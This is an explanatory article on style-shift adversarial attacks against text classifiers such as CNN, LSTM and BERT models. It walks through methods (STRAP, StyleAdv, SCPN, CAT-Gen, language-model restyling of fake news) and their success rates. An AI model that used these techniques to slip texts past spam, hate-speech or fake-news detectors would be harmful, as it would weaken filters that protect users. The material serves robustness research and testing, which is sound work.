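# Style-Shift Attacks on Text Classifiers: Can a Change of Writing Style Alone Defeat CNN, LSTM and BERT Models?

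## What is a style-shift attack, and what does it attack?

A style-shift attack tests a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed categories such as positive and negative reviews. The tester rewrites a text in another style while trying to keep its meaning, then checks whether the classifier's answer changes. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from film reviews. The original review calls a film about hell houses, the horror shows that some churches stage, "an eye-opener" for anyone unfamiliar with Pentecostal practices. A sentiment classifier correctly labelled this review positive. Rewritten in the style of English tweets, the review begins "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea" about such practices, and the classifier labelled it negative.

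Most readers would still take the second version as praise, although it has lost a little of the original meaning ("hell houses" has become "hell"). Qi and colleagues also rewrote the sentence in the styles of Shakespeare, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics, and the classifier got all four right. One rewording out of five therefore changed the answer, which shows that a change of style can fool the classifier but is far too little evidence to tell how often it does.

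Text classifiers filter spam, detect fraud and sort medical information. Some of the people whose texts they handle write in a different style from the training data. A classifier that fails when only the style changes would misclassify some of their texts even without an attacker. Researchers therefore treat the attack mainly as a test of robustness.

### Style, content and register

A text's content is its meaning, and its style is the way it expresses that meaning, including its vocabulary, syntax and tone. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) illustrates the difference with two lines from *Macbeth*, "By the pricking of my thumbs, Something wicked this way comes". The content is a premonition of evil. The style is the rhyme, rhythm and odd choice of words, from which a reader can tell that the lines are old verse.

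Qi and colleagues define style, as is usual in computational work, as common patterns of word choice and sentence construction that are independent of meaning. If style is independent of meaning, a restyled text must keep its correct label, and any change in the classifier's answer is the classifier's mistake. But this independence is an assumption built into the definition. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, cite Hovy's 1987 argument that people who vary their style convey more than the literal meaning of their words.

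Research on automatic rewriting has often treated sentiment as a style, so that turning a complaint into praise counts as a change of style. That kind of rewrite is useless for testing a sentiment classifier, because it also changes the correct label. Content therefore has to include whatever determines the correct label, such as the praise or blame in a sentiment task or the article's claims in fake-news detection.

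A register is a style that belongs to a situation. The same speaker may say "father" in a courtroom and "dad" at home, and legal English and laboratory English are also registers. Troiano and colleagues group registers and genres with the styles that writers adopt deliberately, and separate them from the traces that a writer's personal characteristics leave unintentionally. Style-shift attacks use deliberate styles, such as formal, tabloid and biblical English.

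Style transfer automatically rewrites a text in another style and aims to keep the content the same. Troiano and colleagues describe a system that learns p(t′ | s, t), the probability of an output text t′ given an input text t and a wanted style s. A good output shows the new style, preserves the content, and reads as if a person had written it. Preserving the content is hard, as their own example shows. They turn the formal "Please, let us know of your needs" into the casual "What do you want?", which asks for the same information but could easily sound hostile.

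Changing a sentence from informal to formal alters much of its text, even when a reader would say that the substance is the same. Rao and Tetreault paid people to rewrite informal sentences from a question-and-answer website in a formal style, and collected about 110,000 pairs. For example, "Gotta see both sides of the story" became "You have to consider both sides of the story". In the sample they inspected by hand, 47 percent of the edits involved rephrasing, 46 percent capital letters, 40 percent punctuation and 12 percent the expansion of contractions such as "I'd" (one rewrite can involve several of these). In the half of the collection on entertainment and music, sentences were about 12 words long, and turning an informal one into its formal version took about 29 single-character edits on average but hardly changed its length.

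### How the three kinds of classifier process a sentence

The target classifier is the model whose errors the test measures. Convolutional networks, LSTM networks and BERT are common targets in this research. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) uses exactly these three as its standard classifiers, as do several of the word-substitution studies described below. All three models first turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses, and their final layer assigns a probability to each label. They differ in how they combine the vectors between these two steps.

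A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short word patterns. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) described the version that later robustness tests adopted. A filter slides along the sentence and computes one number at each position, f(w · x + b), where x holds the vectors of the words in the window, w the filter's weights, b a constant and f a simple non-linear function. The network keeps only each filter's largest number. Kim used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters each, so the network represents a sentence of any length as 300 numbers.

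*Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) examined what such filters respond to. In a network trained on reviews of electronic products, one filter gave its highest score, 7.31, to the phrase "poorly designed junk", and the word "poorly" alone supplied 5.47 of that score. Other filters responded most to "utterly useless" or "deserves four stars". A phrase that no filter picks out has no influence on the decision. In a film-review task, the researchers could discard roughly 44 percent of the phrases that filters did pick out and lose no accuracy. So the decision depends on a fairly small set of phrase matches. If a restyled review expresses the same contempt in words that no filter responds to, the network loses its evidence for "negative".

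Training on labelled examples reduces this a little, because it can also adjust the word vectors. Kim found that the closest neighbour of "bad" in the general-purpose vectors was "good", presumably because the two words fill the same slots in a sentence. After training on film reviews, the closest neighbour was "terrible". The network thus learns some synonyms, but only those that help it classify its training reviews.

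A long short-term memory network (LSTM) takes the words one at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. Earlier networks of this type had trouble learning from words far back in a sentence, because the training signal faded over the intervening steps. The LSTM adds a memory cell with three gates, each of them a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every word:

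- new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information
- output = output gate × tanh(new memory), where tanh squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives the example "The two cars that he loves". When the network reaches "he", the forget gate can drop the information that "cars" is plural, and the input gate can store that "he" is singular, which determines the verb form "loves". *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a trained network can also retain an important first word through the rest of the text, or skip words that do not matter. For classification, the last layer uses the information the network has accumulated by the end of the text. Many tests use a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text once in each direction.

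An LSTM can connect words that are far apart, which a CNN with five-word windows cannot do. Its output also depends on word order. This matters for restyling because a new style often moves the words that express the reviewer's opinion. In the review at the start of this section, "eye-opener" went from the last word of the sentence to the second.

BERT (bidirectional encoder representations from transformers) processes all the words in a text together instead of one by one. Each layer recomputes every word's vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words in the text, with weights that depend on the words. "Poor" can therefore have a different vector in "poor service" than in "poor families". The basic version has 12 layers and 110 million adjustable numbers, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

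BERT is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it reads a large collection of unlabelled text with about 15 percent of the words hidden, and learns to predict them from the words on both sides. It also learns to judge whether one passage follows another. In fine-tuning, engineers add a small classification layer and train the model on labelled examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the label comes from the vector of a special marker placed before the text, which serves as a summary of the whole text after passing through all the layers. RoBERTa uses the same design but is trained for longer on about ten times as much text, while ALBERT and DistilBERT are smaller. The term "BERT-type" covers all four models.

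Pretraining may help BERT cope with a change of style, because it exposes the model to a great deal of prose in many styles before fine-tuning, whereas the usual CNN or LSTM starts from ready-made word vectors and learns everything about sentences from the labelled data. But fine-tuning still rewards BERT for using whatever separates the labels in the training set, including style if style differs between the labels.

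Large language models can now label texts from a written instruction alone. However, in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested a prompted decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted label. On the 38 test sets where the published method had learned from the task's own labelled data, the prompted model matched or beat that method on only 4. Fine-tuned encoders such as BERT are also much cheaper to run, and in *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) describe them as still the backbone of document retrieval and of filtering training data for larger models.

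### Adversarial examples in text

An adversarial example is an altered input that makes a model err even though the correct answer has stayed the same. In Qi and colleagues' formal definition, a classifier F correctly classifies a text x with true label y, so F(x) = y. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if its true label is still y but F(x′) ≠ y. The true label must stay the same because a classifier that labels a text negative after a rewrite has turned its praise into blame is correct.

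Researchers first studied adversarial examples in images, where it is easy to preserve the correct label because one can change an image so slightly that nobody sees a difference. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text has no equivalent, because readers can always tell two different strings of words apart, even when only one letter changes. In their example, a BERT classifier correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films". The edited review is still clearly negative, but after larger changes somebody has to check that the original label still applies.

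Morris and colleagues list four conditions that a tester may impose on the altered text: the same meaning, correct grammar, few changed characters, and nothing that makes a reader suspect tampering. They illustrate violations by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the condition on meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar but looks suspicious, because "gonna" and "thee" belong to different centuries. Rewriting the whole sentence in the new style should avoid this clash of styles.

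Two texts with the same meaning can have different correct labels. If the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, as Morris and colleagues note. A style-shift attack therefore makes sense only for tasks whose labels do not depend on style, which rules out identifying an author. Sentiment, news topic and fake-news detection are usually assumed to qualify.

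### Characters, words and whole sentences

Researchers sort attacks by the size of the unit they alter. Character-level attacks misspell words, for example by changing "summer's" to "5umm3r's". The classifier no longer recognises the word, but a person easily corrects it.

Word-level attacks replace words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced one such attack, TextFooler, and tested it on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. TextFooler picks substitutes whose vectors lie close to that of the original word, but it sometimes picks the wrong sense. In one example, it replaced "shows" with "testify", so that a man "testify the ransom money" to another man. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses BERT's own guesses for a hidden word, which fit the sentence better but can change its meaning. BERT may well propose "bad" for the last word of "the food was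 good", so the method needs a separate filter for sentence similarity.

A style-shift attack is a sentence-level attack, which means it rewords a whole sentence at once. Among similar methods, *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (2020) permits any rewording within adjustable limits on similarity and grammar, and another, which Qi and colleagues use for comparison, changes only the syntax. A style-shift attack adds the requirement that the result be in a recognisable style. It does not change the classifier or its training data, and the tester needs to see only the classifier's answers.

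Restyled sentences tend to be more fluent than misspelled or patched ones, but the tester can no longer use the easiest safeguard, a cap on the number of changed characters. Accordingly, Morris and colleagues list paraphrase as the one type of attack that does not aim for a small edit distance. When a rewrite changes most of the words, the tester can confirm that the original label still applies only by judging the meaning.

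The division also limits which evidence is relevant to style-shift attacks. A word-level attack changes wording too, but it searches for the particular words the classifier is sensitive to, and the result need not resemble any style that people use. BERT's well-documented failures under word substitution are therefore weak evidence about style, which has to be tested by changing the style itself.

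### Accuracy, F1 and attack success rate

Accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. F1 concentrates on one class, say fake news, and combines two shares. Precision is the share of articles flagged as fake that really are fake, and recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of the two is low. With TP for fakes caught, FP for real articles wrongly flagged and FN for fakes missed, it comes to

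F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose a tester has 500 fake and 500 real articles. The classifier catches 430 of the fakes and raises 60 false alarms. The tester then restyles all 1,000 articles and runs the classifier again. It now catches 300 fakes and raises 150 false alarms.

| | Original articles | Restyled articles |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught (TP) | 430 | 300 |
| Fakes missed (FN) | 70 | 200 |
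| False alarms (FP) | 60 | 150 |
| Real articles passed | 440 | 350 |
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Before restyling, accuracy is (430 + 440) / 1,000 = 0.87 and F1 is 860 / (860 + 60 + 70) = 0.87. Afterwards, accuracy is (300 + 350) / 1,000 = 0.65 and F1 is 600 / (600 + 150 + 200) = 0.63. Accuracy has fallen by 22 percentage points, which is a relative loss of 25 percent, so it helps to check which of the two a paper reports.

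When the classes are equal in size, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, so a fall to 0.65 wipes out more than half of the classifier's advantage over chance. F1 can be high even for a useless classifier. One that labels every article fake catches all 500 fakes with 500 false alarms, and its F1 is 1,000 / 1,500 = 0.67, which is higher than the restyled run's 0.63. Its macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, is only 0.33 because it scores 0 on real articles. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) uses macro F1 as the main measure in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*.

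Attack success rate measures something else. It is the share of attacked texts for which the tester finds some rewrite that fools the classifier. Testers normally attack only texts that the classifier gets right to begin with. The rate is then tied to what Morris and colleagues call after-attack accuracy, the accuracy that remains once every successful alteration has gone in:

attack success rate = 1 − (after-attack accuracy / original accuracy).

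In Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments, for instance, TextFooler's word substitutions cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp restaurant and business reviews from 95 to 27 percent, a success rate of about 72 percent.

The formula does not apply to the fake-news example, because the tester rewrote every article once, including those the classifier had misjudged. Correct answers fell from 870 to 650, so at least 220 correct answers became errors. The classifier may also have got up to 130 previously misjudged articles right after the rewrite, and each of these would offset one more correct answer that became an error. The share of correct answers lost is therefore between 25 and 40 percent, and the two accuracy figures are not enough to narrow that range.

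The success rate has the opposite effect, because it counts a text as lost if any rewrite fools the classifier, no matter how many others the classifier gets right. The hell-house review would count as a success for the attack even though the classifier got four of its five versions right.

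## How is a sentence rewritten in another style and used as a test?

The simplest way to build a style-transfer program is to train it on pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles. Rao and Tetreault paid people to write such pairs for informal and formal English, but most styles have no such collection. The best-known style-shift attack therefore uses STRAP (style transfer via paraphrasing), a system that makes its own pairs. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) introduced it in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*.

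### How STRAP changes a style

STRAP needs only a collection of sentences in each style. It works in three steps:

1. A paraphrasing model f turns every sentence x in the collection into a plainer sentence z = f(x), ideally with no trace of the original style.
2. For each style, a separate model g learns the reverse step. Given z, it has to reproduce x. The Shakespeare model, for example, learns to turn plain sentences back into Shakespeare's lines.
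3. To restyle a new sentence s, STRAP paraphrases it and then applies the reverse model for the wanted style. The output is g(f(s)).

All these models are fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

The method works only if the first step removes the style. If the "plain" version of a line from Shakespeare still contained "thou", the reverse model would learn to copy the word instead of supplying it. Krishna and colleagues therefore wanted a paraphraser that changes a lot. They started from 50 million pairs, each made of an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart. They threw out pairs that shared more than half their words, had much the same word order or differed in meaning, and trained the paraphraser on the remaining 75,000.

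To check the paraphrases, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish eleven styles. It identified the right style for 88.9 percent of the original sentences but only 42.5 percent of the paraphrases. Guessing would give about 9 percent, so the paraphraser removes much of the style but not all. Still, skipping the paraphrasing step and feeding formal or informal sentences directly to the reverse models reduced the share of outputs in the wanted style from 67.7 to 27.5 percent.

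The eleven styles come from a collection of 15 million sentences, ranging from 27,500 sentences of Shakespeare to 5.2 million English tweets. Qi and colleagues chose five of these styles for their attack: Shakespeare, Tweets, Bible, Poetry (of the Romantic period) and Lyrics. STRAP's best rewrites are convincing. For example, it turned Shakespeare's "Need you my help?" into the tweet "Are yall okay? Like do you need my help??"

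Restyling is much less reliable on average. Krishna and colleagues restyled 1,000 sentences from each style into each of the other ten, and their classifier labelled 48.4 percent of the results as the intended style. Some misses were close, such as poetry that the classifier labelled as lyrics. A separate check rated 71.1 percent of the outputs as fluent.

STRAP can also lose content. It turned "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon" into the tweet "Machine made of straw" because the paraphraser had dropped the word "carbon". The reverse model receives only the paraphrase, so it cannot restore what the first step lost.

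### StyleAdv

Qi and colleagues call their attack StyleAdv. It starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly, and then proceeds as follows:

1. STRAP rewrites the text in several styles.
2. The tester submits the rewrites to the classifier one by one.
3. If the classifier gets any of them wrong, the attack has succeeded. If it gets several wrong, the tester keeps the one closest in meaning to the original, as measured by Sentence-BERT, a model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.
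4. If the classifier gets all of them right, STRAP produces new rewrites from a different random seed, and the tester tries again.
5. The attack fails if it has found no error after 50 queries.

With five styles, 50 queries are enough for ten rounds. Qi and colleagues set the limit because a real system would not allow unlimited queries about one text.

For the review of the film about hell houses, one round was enough. Only the Tweets version fooled the classifier, so it became the adversarial example, and there were no other successful rewrites to compare it with using Sentence-BERT. The procedure sets no minimum similarity, so if only one rewrite fools the classifier, it counts no matter how much its meaning has changed.

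In this example, the paraphrasing may have fooled the classifier, rather than the style. All five versions lost the word "houses", which suggests that the paraphraser dropped it before the restyling step, and the Tweets version hardly sounds like a tweet. One could test this by also submitting the plain paraphrases, without the third step of STRAP, and counting how many fool the classifier. Qi and colleagues compared StyleAdv with two other sentence-level attacks but not with this control, so their results measure the combined effect of paraphrasing and restyling.

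### Two forerunners

Before StyleAdv, researchers had built attacks that reword a whole sentence while controlling one property of the result. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) controlled the syntax in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. Their system, SCPN, learned from the same kind of Czech–English translation pairs that STRAP's paraphraser later used. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, labelled the structure of each sentence. An LSTM-based model then learned from these labelled pairs to paraphrase a sentence into a given target structure.

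The user only has to specify a template, which is the top two levels of the sentence structure, and a second model fills in the rest. For example, the template of "She drove home" is a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Some templates do not suit some sentences. When used to turn "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into a question, SCPN produced "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" A filter that checks word overlap and similarity removes many such failures.

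Iyyer and colleagues picked ten templates at random and counted a sentence as broken if at least one of its paraphrases fooled the classifier. For example, their LSTM classified "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" correctly but misclassified the paraphrase "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". SCPN broke 41.8 percent of the film-review sentences. With the same number of tries, ordinary back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into Czech and back, broke 20.2 percent. Back-translation mostly swapped words and left the syntax unchanged.

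SCPN generates paraphrases without using the classifier's output, but a tester can use that output afterwards to choose among them. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) used SCPN this way for comparison. Its researchers found no published rule for choosing a template, so they submitted all ten paraphrases and kept the one that scored highest on confusing the classifier and preserving the original meaning. Papers that report SCPN results may therefore have selected its paraphrases differently.

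CAT-Gen controls an attribute that should not matter to the label. In their experiments, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *CAT-Gen*, attacked a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews by changing the type of product. The system first learns to copy a review, given its product category. It then learns to write the review for another category, while a separate category classifier steers the wording towards the new product. Finally, it tries every other category and keeps the version that gives the sentiment classifier the most trouble:

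a* = the category a′ that maximises −log p(y | x_a′)

Here y is the correct label and x_a′ is the review rewritten for category a′. The formula picks the version for which the classifier assigns the lowest probability to the correct label.

One positive review of a kitchen knife became a review of a phone case, and the classifier changed its label to "negative". The reviewer had written "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife", which became "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle". The rewrite adds a problem that the reviewer never mentioned, so the new label is partly justified.

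SCPN changes syntax, which is only one component of style, and mostly keeps the vocabulary. CAT-Gen changes what the text is about, which is content rather than style, even if that content should not affect the sentiment.

### Rewriting by instruction

*ParaGuide* (2023) notes that STRAP needs new training for every new style and a large amount of text in that style, and it presents a later style-transfer system meant to avoid this. A large language model needs only an instruction to write in a new style.

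Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, used GPT-3.5 to restyle whole news articles. Their prompt was "Rewrite the following article using the style of" a named publisher. They used CNN or The New York Times for fake articles, and a tabloid, the National Enquirer or The Sun, for real ones. Pairing each style for fake articles with each style for real articles gave four test sets, labelled A to D. They then compared each detector's F1 on the original articles with its F1 on the restyled ones.

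A second form of instruction specifies a tone instead of a publisher. Wu, Guo and Hooi used "objective and professional" and "neutral" to imitate reliable sources, and "emotionally triggering" and "sensational" to imitate unreliable ones. A tone is a more explicit request, because with a publisher's name the language model has to work out what distinguishes, for example, CNN's style from that of other broadcasters.

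The choice of publisher makes this test deliberately hard. The instruction is to rewrite fake news in the style of real news and vice versa, so a detector that relied on style alone would do worse than chance. The resulting loss, averaged over articles, measures the effect of reversing styles, and a random mixture of styles would probably cause a smaller loss.

All the rewrites also come from one language model, GPT-3.5. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, warn that its sensational and emotional articles may be unusually alike. A detector could then be responding to features specific to GPT-3.5's writing rather than to sensational writing in general.

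*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) shows how to make such a test less dependent on one version of an instruction. Wu, Ho and colleagues had a language model rewrite claims, then asked eleven models whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported each one. They told the language model to preserve the meaning while correcting the grammar, improving the flow, matching a conference's style, trying to impress reviewers or making the claim sound more cautious. The researchers wrote five versions of each instruction, assigned one at random to each claim and kept that assignment for every model they tested.

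Four researchers then judged 282 of the altered claims and found 81.8 percent consistent with the originals. The figure was lowest, 74.5 percent, for claims rewritten to impress reviewers. A change of tone can easily alter the content. The request for caution, for example, turned "46.6%" of participants into "approximately 46.6%".

Most of the models showed no significant drop in accuracy. These rewrites were much milder than a tabloid version of a news report. The models could also check each claim against the evidence, which a fake-news detector working from the text alone cannot do. Still, the result shows that restyling by instruction does not automatically cause errors.

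The tester can also search for the instruction itself. Park, Han and colleagues (2024) did so in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, in order to produce training material for better detectors. Their method, AdStyle, shows a language model a list of earlier instructions, each with a score, and asks for a new one with a lower score. The score is

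s = |0.5 − AUC|,

where AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen fake article as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the detector is guessing, so a score near zero marks an instruction that confuses it. From the candidates, the method selects a varied set that confuses the detector and, according to a language model, preserves the meaning. Each selected instruction then applies to every article, so AdStyle adapts to the detector but not to the individual text.

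### Fixed and searched rewriting

Rewritten texts can be used to test a classifier in two ways. In fixed rewriting, the tester rewrites each text without consulting the classifier, then compares the classifier's scores on the originals and the rewrites. This measures average sensitivity, which is how much accuracy the classifier loses when the style changes. In searched rewriting, the tester tries many versions of each text until one fools the classifier or the search reaches a set limit. This measures the worst case the search could find.

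Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, define both measures for the same set of altered texts. Suppose there are N texts with K rewrites each, and let c(i, k) be 1 if the classifier labels rewrite k of text i correctly and 0 if it does not. Then

- average performance = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ c(i, k)
- worst-case performance = (1/N) Σᵢ minₖ c(i, k)

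The hell-house review scores 4/5 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. In one test by Chen and colleagues, a RoBERTa classifier had an accuracy of 95.3 percent on the original texts. With the slightest alterations, its average performance was 90.1 percent and its worst-case performance 35.5 percent. With alterations twice as strong, the figures were 84.5 and 13.5 percent. They generated at least 100 altered versions of each text. The alterations ranged from typing errors to changed syntax and did not include style transfer, but both measures are calculated the same way for style.

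Suppose that every rewrite has a 5 percent chance of fooling a classifier, independently of the others. A fixed test with one rewrite per text would turn 5 percent of the correct answers into errors. A search would succeed on 23 percent of the texts after five tries (1 − 0.95⁵) and on 92 percent after fifty (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real rewrites of one text resemble each other, so the success rate rises more slowly. Still, a success rate above 90 percent, such as Qi and colleagues report for film reviews, does not mean that a typical restyled review has a 90 percent chance of fooling the classifier. Wang and colleagues observed the effect of a wider search directly when the classifier's accuracy fell further as CAT-Gen was given more product categories to choose from.

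Some of the errors that a search finds are specific to one trained model. Wang and colleagues collected CAT-Gen rewrites that had all fooled a CNN, then trained the same kind of CNN again. The new CNN labelled 49.3 percent of them correctly, so roughly half of the errors came from the first training run and not from a weakness that CNNs of this design share.

A search also favours rewrites that wrongly change a sentence's meaning. If STRAP accidentally turns praise into blame, a good classifier changes its answer, and the search stops and records a successful attack. A fixed test includes such rewrites only as often as the rewriting system produces them. It is therefore even more important for people to check the meaning of rewrites found by a search.

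Fixed rewriting has a weakness of its own: as in the invented fake-news example above, new errors and lucky corrections can offset each other in the overall score. *FLUKE* (2025), a robustness test for BERT and large language models, avoids this by comparing the two versions of each text. Its "unrobustness" score is

U = (100/N) Σᵢ |mᵢ − oᵢ|,

where oᵢ and mᵢ are 1 if the classifier is right about the original and the modified text, and 0 if it is wrong. The score counts every change, in either direction. In the fake-news example, U could be anything from 22 to 48.

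The tests also differ in the access they require, though none of them needs the classifier's internal workings.

| Test | Kind of rewriting | Versions of each text | What the tester needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher or tone instruction | Fixed | One per instruction | Predicted labels, after the rewriting is complete |
| StyleAdv | Searched | Up to 50 | The predicted label for each rewrite |
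| SCPN | Searched | Up to 10 | The predicted label for each paraphrase |
| CAT-Gen | Searched | Up to 9, one for each other category | The probability of the correct label |
| AdStyle | Search over instructions, each applied to all texts | One per selected instruction | Scores on a sample of labelled articles |

Fixed rewrites do not depend on the classifier, so other researchers can reuse them. Singh and colleagues ran the publisher-style test sets from 2024 on three language models that Wu, Guo and Hooi had not tested, and every model classified the same articles. StyleAdv searches again for each new classifier, so when its success rates differ between two classifiers, the two have usually misclassified different sentences.

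## How often does a change of style fool BERT?

StyleAdv fooled BERT on 91 percent of the film-review sentences that BERT had classified correctly, but it could try up to 50 rewrites of each sentence. In tests that gave a BERT-type classifier only one rewrite per style, most reported losses were less than 15 points, although one classifier in a 2026 experiment lost more than 50.

### The StyleAdv experiment

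Qi and colleagues ran StyleAdv on three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. HateSpeech contains sentences labelled hateful or clean. AG's News contains short news texts on four topics: world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. SST-2 and HateSpeech each have about 7,000 training sentences, averaging 19 words. AG's News has 128,000 training texts, which are about twice as long.

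Qi and colleagues attacked BERT and two smaller relatives, ALBERT and DistilBERT. For comparison, they also used SCPN, which changes a sentence's syntax, and an older method called GAN, which slightly alters a sentence's numerical representation and generates a new sentence from the result. They could not get GAN to work on HateSpeech or AG's News. On SST-2, it fooled BERT for 26.42 percent of the sentences.

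The table gives the other results in percent. The last column is calculated from the original accuracy and StyleAdv's success rate.

| Task | Classifier | Original accuracy | SCPN success rate | StyleAdv success rate | Accuracy after StyleAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | BERT | 91.71 | 52.84 | 91.47 | 7.8 |
| | ALBERT | 88.08 | 59.98 | 95.51 | 4.0 |
| | DistilBERT | 90.06 | 64.73 | 96.21 | 3.4 |
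| Hate speech | BERT | 92.35 | 6.56 | 51.25 | 45.0 |
| | ALBERT | 90.55 | 7.56 | 59.03 | 37.1 |
| | DistilBERT | 92.50 | 1.36 | 31.00 | 63.8 |
| News topics (AG's News) | BERT | 91.23 | 32.98 | 58.36 | 38.0 |
| | ALBERT | 90.99 | 30.91 | 80.70 | 17.6 |
| | DistilBERT | 91.28 | 51.04 | 89.54 | 9.5 |

Out of every 1,000 film-review sentences, BERT classifies 917 correctly. StyleAdv skips the other 83 because BERT already gets them wrong. The attack succeeds on 91.47 percent of the 917, which is 839 sentences, and fails on 78. BERT therefore classifies only 78 of the 1,000 correctly under attack, an accuracy of about 8 percent.

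An accuracy of 8 percent is far worse than guessing, which would get half of the labels right. Accuracy can fall this low because StyleAdv selects rewrites that fool the classifier. Under the same attack, a classifier that guessed at random would do even worse, since it would almost certainly be wrong at least once in 50 tries. The 8 percent is therefore not an estimate of how BERT would perform on reviews that people wrote in another style. It also counts every rewrite that fooled BERT as valid, although people who checked a sample found that only 49.5 percent had kept the original sentiment.

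StyleAdv fooled every classifier more often than SCPN did on every task. Its successful rewrites also contained fewer grammatical errors. On SST-2 with BERT as the target, an automatic checker found 1.15 errors per StyleAdv rewrite, compared with 3.20 for SCPN.

Which of the three classifiers is easiest to fool depends on the task. DistilBERT was the easiest to fool on film reviews and news but by far the hardest on hate speech. Size does not explain this, because DistilBERT is between the other two in size. Qi and colleagues also used a case-sensitive version of DistilBERT but a case-insensitive version of BERT, so changes in capitalisation could affect DistilBERT but not BERT.

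### What 50 tries contribute

If the 50 tries were independent, an error rate of only 4.8 percent per rewrite would produce the 91.47 percent success rate that Qi and colleagues report for film reviews. The same calculation gives 1.7 percent for news topics and 1.4 percent for hate speech.

By comparison, BERT misclassifies 8.3 percent of the original SST-2 test sentences. The comparison is rough, because StyleAdv starts from sentences that BERT classifies correctly, and rewrites of those are probably easier to classify than the average sentence. Still, StyleAdv could succeed 91 percent of the time even if BERT were not unusually bad at restyled text.

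Real tries are not independent, partly because some review sentences are so clear that hardly any rewording would mislead BERT, while others are already borderline. With such differences, the average error rate per rewrite has to be higher than 4.8 percent to give the same result. For example, suppose 8 percent of the sentences never fool BERT and the rest are equally vulnerable. Each rewrite of a vulnerable sentence would then need a 9.8 percent chance of success, and the average over all sentences would be 9 percent.

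The success rate alone is consistent with an even wider range of average error rates. If exactly one of the 50 possible rewrites fooled BERT for each sentence on which StyleAdv succeeded, the average error rate would be 1.8 percent. If all 50 did, it would be 91.5 percent. Qi and colleagues do not report how often the first rewrite succeeded, which would narrow the range considerably because it amounts to a fixed test with one rewrite per text.

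*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) did measure both quantities. The study used a language model to rewrite factual claims with 15 persuasion techniques, such as slogans and manipulative wording, then tested three classifiers, including RoBERTa, that label claims as true or false. The rewrites had to preserve only the truth value of each claim, not its exact meaning, so they go beyond a change of style.

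When the classifiers saw only short claims from FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, the average rewrite reduced accuracy by at most 13.2 points. Choosing the most damaging of 15 rewrites for each claim reduced accuracy to 4.3 percent or less. When the classifiers also received the relevant evidence from Wikipedia, the average rewrite reduced accuracy by up to 17.9 points, and choosing the most damaging of the 15 reduced it to between 13 and 16 percent.

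StyleAdv's lead over SCPN may also be partly due to more tries. Qi and colleagues allowed every method 50 queries, but SCPN normally has only ten sentence templates. SCPN's success rate on film-review sentences was 52.84 percent. If it made ten tries per sentence, that corresponds to 7.2 percent per independent try, more than StyleAdv's 4.8 percent. If it made 50, the rate per try is 1.5 percent. Qi and colleagues do not say how many paraphrases SCPN submitted, so it is unclear whether restyling a sentence is more effective than changing its syntax or only allows more tries.

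An attack's success rate can vary greatly with the experimental set-up. SCPN fooled BERT on 63.4 percent of AG's News texts in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024), but on 32.98 percent in the StyleAdv experiment. Success rates are therefore best compared within the same experiment.

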